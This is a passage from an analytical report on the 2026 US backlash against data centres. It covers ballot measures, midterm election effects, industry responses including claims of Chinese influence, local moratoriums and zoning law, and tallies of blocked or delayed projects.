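- **Pennsylvania:** This time a Republican attacked a Democrat. Governor Josh Shapiro's opponent accused him of being too favourable to technology companies, and Shapiro then signed an order with stricter rules for data centres. He won another term.

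Advertising followed the same pattern, with Democrats attacking more but Republicans joining in. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centres from January to early September. By the end of the campaign, the total was $311 million across 137 races, with Democrats accounting for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) takes these figures from a Climate Power memo, which cites the advertising tracker AdImpact. The two totals may not cover the same races, but spending clearly rose sharply in the last two months.

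### Letting voters decide

Ballot measures are better evidence of opinion on data centres than candidate races, because people are voting on a question about the buildings. Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first such vote on 7 April 2026. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates tax increment districts of $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. These districts use the extra property tax from a new development to pay for roads, pipes and other supporting work. The rule applies whether or not a district contains a data centre.

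On 2 June, voters in Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people near Los Angeles, approved Measure NDC, a permanent ban on data centres that only another public vote can overturn. An early count showed 86.3% in favour, according to Puresource News. The margin was large partly because the developer had withdrawn in March and nobody ran a formal campaign against the measure. Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, reported that organisers hoped other cities would copy the ban. The industry's Data Center Coalition said afterwards that it showed the area was "closed for business", according to *In a first for the country, voters in Monterey Park ban data centers* (2026).

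On 3 November, dozens of communities voted on data centre measures. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, gave the same total three days later but had raised it to 47 by 29 November, Hunter reports.

| Ballotpedia's count | Restrictions approved | Restrictions rejected | Measures favouring data centres, all rejected | Total |
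|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | 27 | 1 | 13 | 41 |
| 29 November | 33 | 1 | 13 | 47 |

The two counts differ only in six additional restrictions, all of which passed. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026) included a measure only if the question itself was about data centres, and a few measures also covered other things, such as battery storage in Kansas. Other published totals are less reliable. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) describes all 47 measures as moratoriums, but the 6 November count includes only three moratoriums, all six-month pauses in Maine.

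The other 24 restrictions in that count included five full bans and 12 partial ones. Alhambra, California, banned data centres with about 82% of the vote and Edgewater, Florida, with about 77%, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). Several Ohio towns banned only sites that use more than 25 MW. Some measures set conditions instead. Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from certain large developers seeking tax incentives. Grove City, Ohio, now requires residents' approval for projects that cover more than 50 acres, need at least 20 MW or use 500,000 gallons of water a day.

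The 13 measures that favoured data centres won an average of 20.2% of the vote. Four of them were in Wilmington, Ohio, where residents had petitioned against rezoning land for a $6 billion project. Others, including one in Joliet, Illinois, were advisory, so local officials can legally ignore the results.

The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial developments, including data centres. Rejecting the review does not necessarily mean that voters wanted a data centre.

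These results do not represent the whole country. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on the measures, 77% of them for restricting data centres. The 2018 and 2022 midterms each drew more than 100 million voters, so if turnout was similar in 2026, roughly one voter in 400 took part. Ohio and Illinois had 28 of the 41 measures in the first count, and citizens' petitions produced more than half of them, so most of the votes were probably in places with an organised opposition. Still, 77% is close to what Gallup found nationally, and such a consistent defeat is unlikely to be the work of only a few activists.

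Support for the measures did not depend much on party either. According to Mills, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a panel that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that passed restrictions. In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

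### Did data centres decide the midterms?

Opponents of data centres had good reason to claim a victory when Democrats with hard-line positions on the issue ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. By 6 November they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). A swing that large would have carried many opponents of data centres into office even if no voter had cared about the issue.

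Poll results seem contradictory on how much voters cared about data centres. In an October NBC News poll, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. After the election, Buchanan's firm found that AI was the main reason for only 1% of votes. Yet data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to exit polls cited in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

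These findings can all be true, because a voter can name only one issue as the most important but can call a dozen of them major factors. Asking for the most important issue can leave out people who are angry about electricity bills and blame data centres for them. Asking about major factors also counts people who dislike data centres but would have voted the same way anyway. For example, CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican.

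A rough calculation shows how much the most committed voters could have changed. Suppose the 3% in NBC's poll would normally have split evenly between the parties, but data centres led them to vote Democratic by 80% to 20%. The Democratic margin would grow by:

3% × (80% − 20%) = 1.8 percentage points

With Buchanan's 1%, the gain would be 0.6 points. Either gain could decide a very close race but is far too small to explain a landslide. The true effect could be larger if data centres also made voters angrier about the cost of living, or smaller if most of that 3% were already Democrats.

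Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI "boosters" (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). But Republicans in general were much more favourable to data centres than Democrats, and nearly all the incumbents in danger that year were Republicans. To show that the 13 lost because they supported AI, Newsweek would have to compare them with similar Republicans who won.

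In another comparison, however, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, suggests that the attacks lost their force because Republicans had also turned against the industry. Democrats may also have used these ads most in difficult seats, where they would have done worse anyway. Neither comparison can settle the question without accounting for how each district usually votes.

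Three candidates changed their positions on data centres, and their results followed their party rather than their record on the issue. Two Republicans, Rogers and Abbott, lost after supporting a moratorium and an audit respectively. Shapiro, a Democrat, had supported data centres before he tightened the rules, and he won. Three races prove little, but they fit the view that data centres added to a Democratic victory that was coming anyway.

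Climate Power disagrees, citing a poll in which voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points on election day, after neither party had an advantage in August. The poll suggests that Democrats won the argument, but Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and so had a reason to highlight it. The poll also doesn't show how many people changed their vote because of data centres.

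The elections to Georgia's utility commission remain the most convincing case of data centres mattering in a candidate race. The office has few other responsibilities that voters follow, so an unpopular president or a dispute over immigration should matter less there than in a race for Congress. Party loyalty still counts, because candidates run as Democrats and Republicans and the 2026 vote took place on the same day as other elections. But the first two Democratic gains came a year before the national landslide. With the third, Democrats took control of the commission for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates the utility that most of Georgia's new data centres will depend on for power.

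## How do supporters answer the opposition, and does it work?

To win people over in 2026, supporters of data centres corrected claims they considered false, accused opponents of serving China, offered towns better terms and spent heavily on politics, but opposition still grew. Better terms have the best chance of working because they change what residents get, though residents can rarely enforce them.

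### Correcting the facts

In August 2026 President Trump suggested that data centres needed "a little public relations help" (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026, *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic*). His suggestion assumes that people would approve of data centres if they knew more about them.

The industry is right that some fears, such as those about the country's water and farmland, are exaggerated. But knowing that data centres use little water nationally won't reassure people in a town that is short of it. On electricity bills in the PJM region, opponents have the better evidence, so residents who learn more about the issue might object more.

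Virginia has had a large data centre industry for years, yet support there for building more fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, according to Washington Post polling cited in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor explanation for the fall. Bigger projects, higher bills and more critical news coverage are more likely causes.

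Supporters also undermine their corrections by exaggerating. On 31 July Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that a data centre would give a "sleepy town" a "whole bunch of happy residents" and promised "so many jobs", Common Dreams reported. Yue and Zeng found negligible effects on jobs and wages in less populous counties. Anyone who checks Hassett's claim has less reason to trust the same officials about water. Brookings concludes that the backlash is "not just a communications problem" and reflects real worries about the economy.

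### Jobs, China or lower bills

The best way to compare messages is a survey experiment, in which random groups each read a different argument and researchers compare their answers with those of a group that read none. Ordinary polls only give hints. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports a YouGov poll from August 2026 in which 24% of Americans said new data centres were good for the country and 47% said they were bad. Because the question was about the country, the China argument should have helped more than it would with a question about a local site. Among "MAGA Republicans", Trump's most committed supporters, 45% said data centres were good and fewer said they were bad. The argument may have persuaded them, or they may simply trust Trump, who makes it.

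Candidates' behaviour is better evidence of whether supporters' answers work. Bedayn and colleagues reported that nobody in a competitive race was using Trump's message about jobs and taxes. Campaigns often test messages privately before they pay to broadcast them, so if the party had a message that reliably won people over, its candidates would probably have used it. The Senate Republicans' campaign arm warned that anger over data centres could cost the party a seat. In the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers*, a Republican official acknowledged that the White House had its own message but said candidates should do "what's best for their community".

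### Is China behind the opposition?

In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money" (political money from hidden donors). On 4 June Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed "strong evidence" of foreign influence campaigns linked to China and asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*). In March the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had said he was not sure such campaigns were happening (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S*).

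Supporters who blame the opposition on foreign influence mix up three claims. Foreign states spread complaints about data centres, and foreign donors fund some national groups that oppose them. But there is very little evidence for the claim that would matter most to a township board, that someone abroad caused a particular town to protest.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for more American computing capacity, gives the fullest account of Chinese and Russian state media coverage of data centres. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for higher energy prices in October 2025, as did the newspaper China Daily in March 2026. Russia's RT promoted campaigns for bans in four states. China's criticism is hypocritical, because it pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. But these outlets publish under their own names, and probably few Americans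 get information about their electricity bills from China Daily.

OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used in a covert campaign, whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, according to its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The operators posed as Americans and made comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, which they posted on X beside links to genuine news stories. Most of the posts OpenAI found in this campaign and a related one got little or no response. OpenAI's finding that the campaign had no visible effect is fairly convincing, because the company needs data centres and would benefit if people believed in a powerful Chinese plot. The comics' main claim, that data centres raise capacity prices and households pay, is also close to what PJM's market monitor says.

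X later searched 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts and found about 200, or 0.1%, posting about data centres, Walker reported. The security company Alethea also found Russian and Iranian activity, but its report *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes this as coming on top of "genuine local opposition". Alethea said it did not try to measure impact, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). Richards checked Alethea's examples and found that nearly all translated, reposted or reworked American journalism and research, such as thermal footage of data centres that PBS had broadcast.

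Fake images do not prove that a foreign government is involved either. Hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "History of Wisconsin" publish AI-generated pictures of farmland with slogans against data centres mown into the fields. 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* treats them as spam that follows whatever Americans are worried about.

### Foreign donors

The claims about donors rest on tax filings and published lists of grants, so the money itself is well documented. People often misunderstand what the totals mean, however. All four of these appear in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report:

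| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than $2 billion | Money from six foreign-linked charities to US advocacy groups of many kinds |
| About $278 million | Gifts from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, to six US nonprofits, 2017–2023 |
| More than $39 million | Foreign donations to 12 groups that oppose data centres |
| $1.255 million | A Swiss billionaire's foundation's 2024 grant to the charitable arm of one group that later called for a moratorium |

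The Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026) presents the $2 billion as money for groups "opposing data centers". The $39 million, about 2% as much, is a much better estimate of that funding. But it measures what the groups received, not what they spent on data centres, and most of it came from Swiss, British and Danish donors rather than Chinese ones. Jason Isaac, whose American Energy Institute produced the estimate, names recipients such as 350.org and the Sierra Club in the Washington Examiner's *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026). Both are climate or environmental groups that were active long before AI data centres became controversial.

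Singham's network is the most plausible link to China. The institute cites a New York Times investigation that found the network's output closely aligned with Chinese government positions. An allied group, CodePink, has attacked Meta's Louisiana campus. But much of the institute's evidence about the network concerns American limits on chip exports, and no group in the network has faced charges under the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register.

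The institute also sees a sign of coordination in the national moratorium bill, which Bernie Sanders introduced 107 days after more than 230 groups had asked Congress for one, but lobbying normally works this way. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* and a Heritage Foundation commentary, *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026), both criticise Sanders for inviting two academics with Chinese government ties to a panel at the Capitol. The panel took place a month after he introduced the bill, so it can't have been the reason for the bill. Owen himself expects Chinese propaganda "won't derail" American plans, though it could make them more expensive.

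Sam Lyman, who wrote the institute's report, used to be policy director at Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company. The grants are still real, and Lyman concedes that residents have "legitimate concerns" about water and energy. He reasonably proposes that advocacy groups disclose foreign funding, arguing that local debate works only when the public can see who is paying for the campaigns. The same reasoning would require developers to reveal who is behind a data centre before the town votes on it.

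### Did anyone abroad start a local protest?

Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian lead investor in Stratos, made the most specific accusation. In May 2026, after hundreds of people protested in Box Elder County, he claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". Richards reports that he later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit. No one has shown that the protest had a foreign connection.

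The reports that House Republicans cited show shared funding and similar messages, but Portuondo points out that they do not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Davidson and Portuondo (2026) report in *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* that officials in Guthrie's own strongly Republican Kentucky district were also resisting data centres.

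The speed of the change in public opinion is also hard to explain with foreign money. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites Heatmap polls in which registered voters were evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025 and 71% were opposed the following May. A few hundred accounts with hardly any readers could not have caused that shift, and foreign charities had been giving to American environmental groups for years before it. Masley accepts that fringe groups, some linked to Singham's network, have helped block projects in one or two places. National groups can also help residents by explaining zoning law or sharing leaflets. But where most people already object, many of the protests would probably have happened without them.

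Trump undercut the committee on the day it sent its letter. Asked whether he was worried that China was funding the movement, he said "No, I'm not worried about it", adding "they do things to us, and we do things to them". The Washington Examiner reported this as a denial, though he did not say the claim was false. By the end of August he was saying that China "could not be happier" with the opposition.

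Residents who went to a council meeting because of a well or an electricity bill know that China did not send them, so the accusation is unlikely to persuade them.

### Offering better terms

On 21 October 2026 Trump urged developers to pay a "dividend" to host communities, their residents or both. He said financial agreements had changed local views, but he gave no example or amount, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026).

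In a small township, a developer could easily afford it. Paying each of Saline Township's 2,200 people $1,000 a year for 20 years would cost:

2,200 × $1,000 × 20 = $44 million

The dividend is about 0.6% of the $7 billion project. Paying the same dividend in a county of 400,000 people would cost $400 million a year, so the developer would have to decide who counts as a neighbour.

Payments can also backfire. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, and 51% said yes. When the researchers added an offer of compensation, only 25% did (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). Some people were apparently willing to accept the site as a civic duty but not for money. Few Americans seem to regard hosting a data centre as a duty, so the effect would probably be weaker, but residents could still see a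 payment as a bribe.

In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, to replenish more water than it uses, and not to ask towns for property tax cuts. It also promised jobs and AI training for local people. These commitments address several of the main complaints and go beyond the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which deals mostly with electricity. But they are company policy, and residents generally can't sue a company for changing its policy.

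A community benefits agreement is a contract, usually between a developer and a coalition of residents' groups, unions and charities. The developer typically promises local hiring, a community fund, and limits on noise or traffic. In return, the groups support the project or agree not to fight it. A court can enforce a specific promise, such as paying $2 million by a certain date, much more easily than a vague promise to "seek to hire locally".

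| Kind of promise | Who makes or signs it | Who can usually enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company alone | Nobody |
| Agreement with a township | Developer and local government | The local government |
| Community benefits agreement | Developer and community groups | The groups that signed |
| Condition in a permit or electricity tariff | A public agency | The agency, and sometimes a court |

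Saline's settlement belongs in the second row, so residents would probably have to rely on the township to enforce it. It is also weak evidence that money changes votes, because the board was facing a lawsuit when it settled.

In June, O'Leary gave up half of the Stratos site in Box Elder County, but county leaders later banned large data centres despite the concession. He had called the protesters Chinese proxies a few weeks before he made it, which probably hurt his case.

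In Saline, Tucson and Box Elder County, better terms came only after a refusal or a public backlash. Other towns could sensibly conclude that they should refuse first and negotiate afterwards. Developers who want to avoid that would have to make their best offer before the first vote, in a form residents can enforce.

### Spending on elections

Leading the Future, the best-known political fund for the AI industry, is a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. According to Brookings, it started with $140 million, reportedly including $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its stated purpose is to find and support "pro-AI candidates". In November 2025, a related nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI policy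 instead of separate state laws.

This money is meant mainly to influence who writes the rules for AI, and it could matter in a congressional primary where few people vote. It is much less useful for getting a data centre built, because a township board or local referendum often decides that. In candidate races, Democrats, who attacked data centres more often, paid for about three-quarters of the advertising that mentioned them. So the industry's supporters were probably outspent on this issue, even though its donors are among the richest people in the country.

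Large donations also help opponents who say a few rich people are imposing data centres on everyone else. The Guardrails Alliance, which employees of leading AI companies set up to campaign for more oversight, raises small donations with the slogan "AI billionaires are buying our elections".

### The White House after the midterms

On 23 July Trump told technology companies that they had to convince communities "how great these things are". "You can't fight it," he said. "You have to go with it" (Raw Story's *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints* (2026)). But five days after the midterms, the White House's Hassett, who in July had promised that residents would be happy, said that the president respects local decisions to reject data centres (EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Trump Respects Communities Opposing Data Center Projects* (2026)).

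This concedes less than it appears to, because no federal agency could have overruled those towns anyway. Hassett also said the industry still had plenty of room to grow. The White House can comfortably hold both positions only while enough other towns accept data centres.

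## How do US towns and states stop, delay or shape projects?

Towns and states can refuse a data centre, pause new applications or set conditions on what a developer builds. Each of these tools has a weakness. For example, a small town may be unable to afford to defend a refusal in court.

| Tool | Legal basis | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a rezoning | Zoning powers that the state gives to local governments | The developer can sue, and some land needs no rezoning |
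| Moratorium | A state moratorium law, or general zoning and safety powers | It expires, and may not reach projects that already have approval |
| Permanent ban | A change to the zoning code, or a public vote | Courts in some states object if a town excludes a lawful use everywhere |
| Limits on size, noise or cooling | Zoning code or permit conditions | A developer that meets the limits can build |
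| Lawsuit by residents | Zoning, open-meetings and environmental laws | It is slow and expensive, and a judge may not let residents take part |
| Recall of officials | State law or a city charter, where either allows it | The vote comes after the decision and does not cancel it |
| State law | The legislature's power over its own towns | It needs a majority and usually the governor's signature |

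### Why Saline Township gave in

American courts usually defer to local zoning decisions. Since a 1926 Supreme Court case about the village of Euclid, Ohio, they have generally upheld a decision if reasonable people could disagree about it. A gap in Saline Township's zoning map weakened its refusal, even though the refusal seemed to meet that standard.

The township's zoning included an industrial category that would have allowed a data centre, but the township had not assigned any land to it. Related Digital's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing", Inside Climate News reported. A Michigan township can lose in court if it unreasonably excludes a lawful use altogether, so the developer could challenge the township's zoning as a whole instead of arguing about one site.

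The landowners also planned to claim damages if the township did not settle. Its lawyers mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute. A judgment of that size in Saline would have cost:

$50 million ÷ 2,277 residents ≈ $22,000 per resident

The same sum is less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, had called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible", according to Planet Detroit. After more than two hours in a closed meeting, the board voted 4–1 to settle, with only its supervisor, James Marion, still opposed. Lucas told residents that the vote did not mean the board supported the data centre, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025).

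The refusal led to fewer concessions than the final terms suggest. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that, before the first vote, the developer had already promised to avoid water-intensive cooling and to buy a bond that would pay for demolition. The new terms included paying to fix neighbours' wells if the data centre's operations dried them up. The settlement also set a noise limit of 55 decibels.

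Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have demanded far more money or fought on. The township had some leverage because several high-voltage lines with enough unused capacity for the project cross the land. The developer said in its lawsuit that this was probably the site's "most important and unique" feature. But the site's value also gave the developer a reason to sue, and the township could have used its leverage only by risking a judgment it could not afford.

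Residents then lost their chance of a referendum. On 14 January 2026 the board rezoned the land as industrial, believing the court had ordered it to. Two weeks later it changed the zoning back to agricultural, because a court cannot tell a township how to zone, ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported. That left no rezoning for a referendum to overturn, and the settlement still allowed the data centre. According to The Sun Times News, another township attorney told the board that a moratorium would not have stopped the project either. Construction had started in November, according to the technology site devtake.

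Lucas thinks other communities may be better able to resist, because Saline's main weakness was its lack of industrial land. A township could zone a suitable area for industry, with strict conditions, before a developer chooses a site. That would make it harder to accuse the township of excluding data centres, but the township would have to accept that somebody might build one there.

### When a moratorium is legal

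A moratorium lets officials postpone a decision on a particular project until they have written rules. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys the law in all 50 states and finds that at least 13 have statutes setting out how a local government can impose one. In most other states, local governments rely on general zoning and public-safety powers, which gives developers more to dispute in court.

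The highest courts in Pennsylvania and Virginia have ruled that local governments cannot impose development moratoriums. Loudoun County, Virginia, therefore decided that it could not pause applications, and instead ended "by-right" approval, under which a company that met the written standards could build without a vote. Each new data centre now needs a special exception from the county, a requirement that, unlike a moratorium, does not expire. Many other counties have made similar changes and require noise studies and public hearings, according to *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026).

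The US Constitution also limits moratoriums, because the government must pay for property it takes. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking, but suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of halts of more than a year. Courts tend to look at whether officials used the time to study the problem and draft rules, so a council that keeps renewing a moratorium without doing either risks a lawsuit.

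Many moratoriums have basic drafting faults. Bommarito examined 348 texts, including some for solar farms, wind turbines and batteries, and found that 59% did not define what they restricted. The legal standing of Michigan's moratoriums is especially uncertain. At least 34 communities there have paused data centres, but no appeals court in the state has upheld a moratorium longer than six months.

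### More than 300 moratoriums

By early November 2026 the University of Virginia's DIGS lab, which studies data centre policy, had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states. Of those, local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, Hunter reports. The three-month total of 196 exceeds the total for the first five months of the year. The lab found only 28 for September, so the pace appears to have slowed, though the lab was still compiling records for October.

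The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so fewer than 1% have a moratorium on the lab's list. Other counts are higher. GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings, counted 632 in September, according to *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026). The lab counts moratoriums it has reviewed and found to be in force, while GatherGov extracts pauses from meeting records, which probably explains much of the difference.

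The most common length among the 126 moratoriums in the lab's database is one year. Local governments have extended at least 25 of them. California law limits a moratorium's first term to 45 days and its total length to two years, so several cities there started with 45 days and then added months or years.

Many of the places that acted had no data centre proposal. Hunter names seven, including Oshkosh, Wisconsin, and Broken Arrow, Oklahoma, but does not give a total. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes several more. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after a company proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centres until 2031, citing its limited water supply. This halt is far longer than the one at Lake Tahoe, so the county could find it hard to defend.

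A council is on safer legal ground if it passes a moratorium before a developer applies. After that, the developer can argue that the moratorium is aimed at one company, and may already have a right to continue under the old rules. In Charlotte, North Carolina, campaigners went door to door in a neighbourhood where a data centre was already under construction. *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) reports that the city council unanimously passed a 150-day moratorium in June. However, a pause on new development does little for people living beside a site where work has begun.

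Many moratoriums expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. Local governments will then have to adopt permanent rules, extend the pause or start accepting applications. The effect of the 2026 moratoriums depends largely on those decisions, because a one-year pause may hardly matter to a developer that would have waited two years for electricity anyway.

### Memphis and Aurora said no, then partly yes

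Some councils have rejected long pauses on data centre construction. An 18-month moratorium failed in Memphis in October 2026 when the City Council split 6–6. An earlier meeting about it had led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall, according to *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026). The council then stopped approvals for 135 days, until about early March 2027.

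Memphis has agreed to spend 25% of the tax revenue from xAI's Colossus data centre within five miles of the site, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. Officials proposed dividing $3.3 million from fiscal year 2026 among nine projects. A long moratorium would have delayed any similar revenue from new sites without ending the payments from Colossus.

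The city council in Aurora, Colorado, rejected a data centre moratorium in late October, and residents shouted "shame" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). About four weeks later, the council passed one that runs through September 2027. Vantage Data Centers abandoned a proposed site in the city because of concerns about nearby neighbourhoods. Microsoft is still going ahead with a data centre in Aurora (Harford, 2026, *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*).

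### Rules on size, noise and cooling

A town willing to accept data centres on certain terms can write those terms into its zoning code. Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026) reports that Aurora passed the ban in September 2026, but its council could not agree on how far future data centres should be from homes. The cooling rule was probably easier to pass because developers can meet it by using more electricity, whereas a large enough required distance from homes can rule out a site.

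Design rules are less likely than a ban to provoke a lawsuit, since they leave the developer a way to build. But their effect depends on the limits and thresholds they set. A noise limit in ordinary decibels can miss a low hum, and a rule that applies from 100 MW doesn't cover a 99 MW site, even one next to a school. News From The States reports that local governments can also be tempted to relax their rules to win tax revenue. Setting the rules before a developer makes an offer reduces that temptation.

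### Lawsuits and recalls

Residents sometimes stop a project by making it slow and uncertain. In July 2026 QTS abandoned a plan for a 2,100-acre data centre complex beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after years of planning, local protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global. Virginia's towns cannot pass moratoriums, so lawsuits matter more there.

Courts can also keep residents out of a case. A judge would not let Kathryn Haushalter join the Saline case, in which she had argued that the board broke Michigan's open-meetings law by settling without a public vote. Lawsuits are most useful before a developer has its permits and financing, but construction had already begun when she and other residents filed a separate complaint against the township in January.

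TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers are now also suing over refusals and have started to win. They can usually afford a longer case than the town can.

Recalls put pressure on officials personally, and the recall in Independence, Missouri, gave politicians elsewhere a reason to be careful. But the data centre's tax incentives stayed in place after the council member who had supported them left office. A town that has signed a contract usually has to honour it, whoever is in office.

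### New York acts and Maine's governor refuses

Developers can't avoid a statewide moratorium by moving to the next county, as they can with a town's. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one. It covers new hyperscale data centres and lasts up to a year. Lawmakers had earlier introduced a three-year version that would have required environmental and social impact assessments, according to Perkins Coie (2026), a law firm.

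The minimum project size a state moratorium covers can matter as much as how long it lasts. The Rockefeller Institute compared bills in several states and found thresholds from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin. One New York proposal used 20 MW. A 1 MW threshold would cover many ordinary data centres unrelated to AI, while a 100 MW threshold would cover only the largest sites.

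Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in the town of Jay that, she said, had "strong local support". Local control can favour construction when a town wants a data centre. A statewide ban takes that decision away from towns, as West Virginia's law does for towns that oppose one.

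By July, lawmakers in 14 states other than New York had considered bills to ban or delay data centres. Six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed one. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that governors and legislators were reluctant to copy New York, while cities and counties went ahead without them.

The November elections may change that. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both called for statewide pauses before winning their governorships. A full moratorium will probably require legislation, but governors can take some steps alone. By early August, Hinojosa's predecessor, Greg Abbott, had ordered a pause on new grid connections in Texas along with his audit of data centres.

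### The federal moratorium bill

The national moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed would also cover upgrades to existing data centres, and it would last until Congress passed laws on AI. According to S&P Global (2026), those laws would have to:

- require the government to review AI products before their release
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates
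- stop data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- let people approve or reject data centres locally.

The last condition would give places like Saline a power they now lack. But most of the conditions concern AI in general, and Congress could spend years arguing about how to share the wealth from AI while construction remained on hold. S&P Global said the bill's broad scope and vagueness suggested "theatrics".

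The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Democrats, who are divided on a national ban, had secured 54 seats by 6 November. Even if it passed, Trump would almost certainly veto it. For now, its main use is to make charging data centres for the grid look moderate.

### How much have opponents stopped?

The most widely quoted figures on blocked or delayed projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It counted 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 and 45, worth $68 billion, in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

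The $130 billion in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) combines "blocked" and "delayed" projects, though people often repeat it as if all of it had been cancelled. The public summary gives no minimum length for a delay to count, and the group sells the full list of projects. The figure also uses the announced value of each whole project, so a $10 billion campus adds $10 billion whether it is delayed by a month or never opens.

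Counts of cancellations are much smaller. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Relae, which also tracks these disputes, later counted 16 projects, worth a combined $64 billion, that community opposition stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

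For comparison, Industrial Info Resources lists 2,441 US data centres, worth $2.48 trillion, that developers plan to start building between 2026 and 2028. Data Center Watch's total for the first half of 2026 is:

($130 billion + $68 billion) ÷ $2,480 billion ≈ 8%

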